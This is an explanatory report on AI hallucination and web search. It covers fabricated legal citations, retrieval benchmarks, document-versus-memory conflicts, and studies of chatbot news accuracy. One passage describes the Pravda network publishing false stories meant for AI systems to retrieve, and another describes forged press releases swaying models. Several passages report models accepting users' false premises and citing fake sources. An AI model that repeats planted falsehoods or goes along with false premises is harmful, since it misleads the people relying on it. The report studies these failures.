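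One false claim can also make a whole document unusable. Artificial Analysis applies this standard in its version of a legal-work test developed by the company Harvey. Three judges grade each document a model produces, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is a harsh measure of ability, but it is close to how a court treats a brief.

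### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases invented by a model. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions for citing 15 nonexistent cases and including eight invented quotations.

A citation to a nonexistent case is especially hard to spot because a model can produce all of its parts in the right form: the names of two parties, a volume, a page and a year. The only way to detect the error is to look up the case, which takes a few minutes and which these lawyers evidently did not do.

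The eightfold increase came when more lawyers were probably using models, and when judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases. It does not mean that models became worse at law, since they made fewer errors on closed-book questions over roughly the same period. The tracker counts only the fabrications that somebody noticed, and nobody can convert its total into an error rate without knowing how many filings were written with AI. Its cases do show that trained professionals, who had a duty to check and good reason to fear the penalty, accepted false answers because they looked like true ones.

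## Why looking things up does not remove the problem

A model that searches a database of court cases before it answers should be less likely to cite a case that doesn't exist. For short questions with a single answer, search removes most errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking can answer 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with web search. They consider this close to the highest possible score because the test has an estimated error rate of about 3%.

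Search also supplies news from after a model's training cutoff. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day's questions came from that day's BBC News stories in six languages, and each question had five possible answers. On the stories for the United States and Canada, chatbots chose the right answer 89% to 97% of the time with search and 51% to 61% of the time without it. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got less than one wrong with search and about 12 wrong without it.

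The list of options made these questions easier. On one day's questions, which were asked both ways, accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them.

The benefit of search also seems to vary between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, has one part made up of trivia questions that models answer from memory (Google DeepMind, 2025) and another that they answer with search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the first and 73.2% on the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 63% on both. The two parts use different questions, so comparing a model's scores gives only a rough estimate of how much search helps it.

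### Where errors enter

The table divides retrieval into five steps and gives an invented error for each, using the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| The model writes a search query | It searches for "Murakami Nobel Prize" because the user mentioned Murakami |
| A search program fetches documents | It finds only an article from September 2023 that lists Murakami among the favourites |
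| Software selects passages for the context | It keeps the start of the press release and drops the sentence that names Fosse |
| The model writes the answer | It treats a favourite as the winner, or fills a gap from memory |
| The model attaches citations | It correctly names Fosse but cites a page about the 2022 prize |

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details. Chatbots misread the correct source in only 3.3% of cases. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right source. They acknowledge that the chatbot writes the query and chooses among the results, so a better search program would not prevent all of these errors. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so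 the smaller categories are uncertain.

A mistake in the user's question can carry over into the search query. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, a BBC article reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a set of conservative proposals, and attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The researchers altered the question to ask for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. Four leading chatbots scored 88% to 96% on the unaltered questions and 19% to 70% on the altered ones. The researchers think the models accept the user's version of events and then search for material that fits it.

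The language of a question affects which documents the search finds. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. On a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models answered from English maritime sources, which gave 10–12%. The researchers sent every query from American servers, which may have favoured English pages. They also concede that such answers would be defensible as general knowledge. Some answers counted as errors therefore reflect disagreement between sources rather than falsehood.

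Even a model that has the right document may use it badly. Another part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* tests whether models can answer from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on this part, lower than on the search questions. A model can also add details from memory, as Llama 3.1 70B apparently did when it named a Japanese temple that the supplied paragraphs about Steve Jobs did not mention.

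Citations can make a bad answer look well supported. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of six chatbots, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of its answers, and ranked third. How often a chatbot cited pages had no statistically significant relation to its accuracy, although six chatbots are too few to rule one out. Columbia Journalism Review compared eight AI search engines in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* and judged all of them bad at citing news.

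### When the documents are not enough

A search may return an article that describes the Nobel ceremony and lists the favourites but doesn't name the winner. A careful reader would keep looking or admit to not knowing, but a model may answer with a name from the article, because the article makes those names more probable in its output.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) proposes a way to tell whether a wrong answer began with the search or with the model. A language model first judges whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to infer the answer. A second check then sorts each reply into correct, abstained or hallucinated, where "hallucinated" means any wrong answer. If the documents were sufficient, a wrong answer is the answering model's failure. If they were insufficient, the search failed first, and the answering model then failed to abstain. The paper found that leading models of 2024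 did well with sufficient documents but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names in a question switched off the model's default of declining to answer. An incomplete document full of familiar names might also do this, but this is speculation.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered from memory. In questions about artworks and research papers, models were more likely to abstain when the works were invented and to answer wrongly when they were real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model has usually encountered some trace of an obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right. An incomplete document may lead a model to guess for the same reason.

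A strict instruction to answer only from the documents would prevent some of these errors, but it would also make a model decline to answer when it has correctly learned a fact that the documents lack. If the article on the ceremony omits the winner but the training text reported Fosse's prize, the most useful reply is "Fosse", with a note that the article doesn't name him.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

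*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A document may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, two documents may contradict each other, or the model's knowledge may be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when a user rephrases the question.

Experiments on the first kind have produced results that look incompatible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a finding that models kept their learned answer 47% of the time with one that they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to how coherent the documents were. Its own experiments separate three situations:

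- The model sees only the contradicting document and the question.
- The model has already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and then sees the document.
- The prompt tells the model either to rely only on the document or to use its own knowledge.

In the first situation, models followed the document at least 95% of the time in nearly every result, however well they knew the fact. The paper also reports that all five models tested were less likely to follow a document that contradicted a popular fact, but popularity can only have made a small difference in the first situation, since models followed almost every document there.

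Basic retrieval resembles the first situation, because the software supplies the documents before the model writes anything. This helps when the model's knowledge is out of date, but it also means a forged press release would probably persuade even a model that had learned the right name.

*Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks that required a passage, the model's own knowledge, both or neither. When a task required either one, models performed worse if the two conflicted. They had trouble giving answers that contradicted what they had learned, and false passages distracted them when they should have relied on memory. They kept to their own knowledge more often when the passage was less plausible.

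Altering one attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens, is not a reliable way to make a model prefer either the document or the learned fact. Earlier work had identified heads that seemed to promote one or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* describes later experiments in which the same heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two.

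No fixed preference would be right every time anyway, as four versions of the Nobel question show.

| Situation | Always follow the document | Always follow memory |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine release names Fosse, but the training text ended before the prize | right | wrong |
| A forged release names Murakami, but the training text reported Fosse | wrong | right |
| The user asks whom the forged release names | right | wrong |
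| The release and the training text both falsely name Murakami | wrong | wrong |

A developer who builds a tool for one purpose can decide in advance how it should handle conflicting information. For example, a tool that summarises contracts should follow the contract. But a general assistant has to handle all four situations, and a forged release can be worded exactly like a genuine one.

A model that judges retrieved documents by their plausibility can wrongly reject accurate reports of surprising events. The capture of Nicolás Maduro, for example, would seem implausible to a model trained on text from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro treated genuine search results from 2026 as possible satire. Using plausibility to detect forged documents may therefore make a model worse at accepting real news.

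Suzgun and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off. In 8.2% of all errors, a chatbot had retrieved the evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and below 10% for each of the other five chatbots. Gemini 3 Pro was the third most accurate of the six, and the researchers suggest that this behavior helps its overall accuracy but makes its errors harder to predict.

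### Supported by a source, or true?

Researchers who study retrieval distinguish faithfulness, which is whether a source supports the answer, from factuality, which is whether the answer is true. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded an answer that was faithful but false. It asked several models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies, and it linked to fake news articles as evidence.

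The opposite can also happen. One of the BBC articles in Suzgun and colleagues' test gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 kilometres), but the usual figure is 4,096 kilometres. The researchers scored answers against the article, so a chatbot that chose the usual figure lost the point. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
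| The source supports it | *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1791, citing a page that gives the date | King Charles intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles |
| The source does not support it | The border is 4,096 km long, from an article that gives 2,500 miles | SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, citing a paper that excludes it |

The last example comes from Fan and colleagues. The cited paper exists and the reference is correct, so a user who only checked that the link worked would miss the error.

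*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures whether the cited pages support each statement and whether those pages are credible, using fact-checking databases and ratings of news outlets. This would catch the fake articles about the king, but not an honest mistake by a reputable newspaper.

Some publishers try to mislead models. The Decoder describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge numbers of false stories for AI systems to find. Six of ten chatbots repeated one of these stories as fact. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, but then began to use its posts on a Russian social network.

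NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder attributes the increase partly to web search, which exposed the chatbots to unreliable sources. The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), although that audit used only ten false claims.

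Chatbots did better in a more recent test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes the test, which used 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions differ from those in NewsGuard's regular audits, so the test does not show how much chatbots have improved.

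### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* tests a harder task than SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge opens the sources and checks five claims from each answer. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or the source does not support it. In programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that do not exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one.

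The table shows hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
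| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. It helped both models most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the answer depends on the details of a particular document. GPT's rate in law and Claude's in programming rose slightly, but these increases could be due to chance.

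A model without search has to recall both a fact and a document that states it, and a true claim fails if the cited source does not contain it. The high rates without search therefore do not mean that most of the models' claims were false.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that search reduced Claude's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content remained more common, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. Search therefore makes wrong references much rarer, but a real paper may still not contain what the model attributes to it. One cause is that the models could not open PDF files, the format in which many papers are published. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT did, which the researchers think explains much of the difference between the two models.

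Errors can also accumulate over a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. By then the wrong reference is part of the context, and the model may treat it like any other text there.

The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, its verdict about content matched the human verdict 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Its errors could shift the rates by several points, but they cannot explain the gap between 95% accuracy on SimpleQA and a hallucination rate of 30% or more here.

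Most of the legal questions in *HalluHard* come from an earlier Stanford University study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Magesh, Surani and colleagues. They tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve legal documents before answering, and found that the tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the products and their underlying models have changed. The legal hallucination rates in *HalluHard*, 33.0% and 35.6% with search, are newer but not comparable, because they come from general models and are based on individual claims.

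### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest studies of AI answers about the news, run by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries had professional journalists judge answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

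The 45% is not a hallucination rate, because an answer can be entirely true and still have a serious sourcing problem. The 20% for major inaccuracies is closer to one, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details. If all major inaccuracies count as significant problems, at least 6% of the answers had both a major inaccuracy and a serious sourcing problem, since 31% and 20% add up to 51%.

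The rate of sourcing problems varied widely around the average. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell during 2025, from 51% in the BBC's own earlier study to 37% in the later one.

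Different tests also rank the assistants differently. GPT-5 made more errors than the other leading chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found that ChatGPT was the most accurate, with a factual error in about 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The tests used different questions and probably different versions of the models, so neither ranking reliably shows which assistant to trust.

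Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports the first results of a continuing benchmark. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. No chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions, but several presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact does not say in its introduction or summary of findings whether the chatbots could search the web, so those findings do not show whether the outdated answers came from memory or from old pages.

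The answer about King Charles came from a separate trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Its reporters asked models about claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. When the reporters asked again after publishing each article, all the models that had been wrong about the window answered correctly, but two Gemini models still described a fake picture of the Earth as real. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

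Google objected that Full Fact used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, so the models may have had more information to find by then. OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images.

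The corrections suggest that better documents can help where a better model would not. In a more systematic test, reported in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, leading models working from memory alone scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Web search improved the results unevenly, and carefully selected evidence helped most. Such evidence exists only after somebody has checked the claim, and Full Fact first questioned the models just before it published its own checks.
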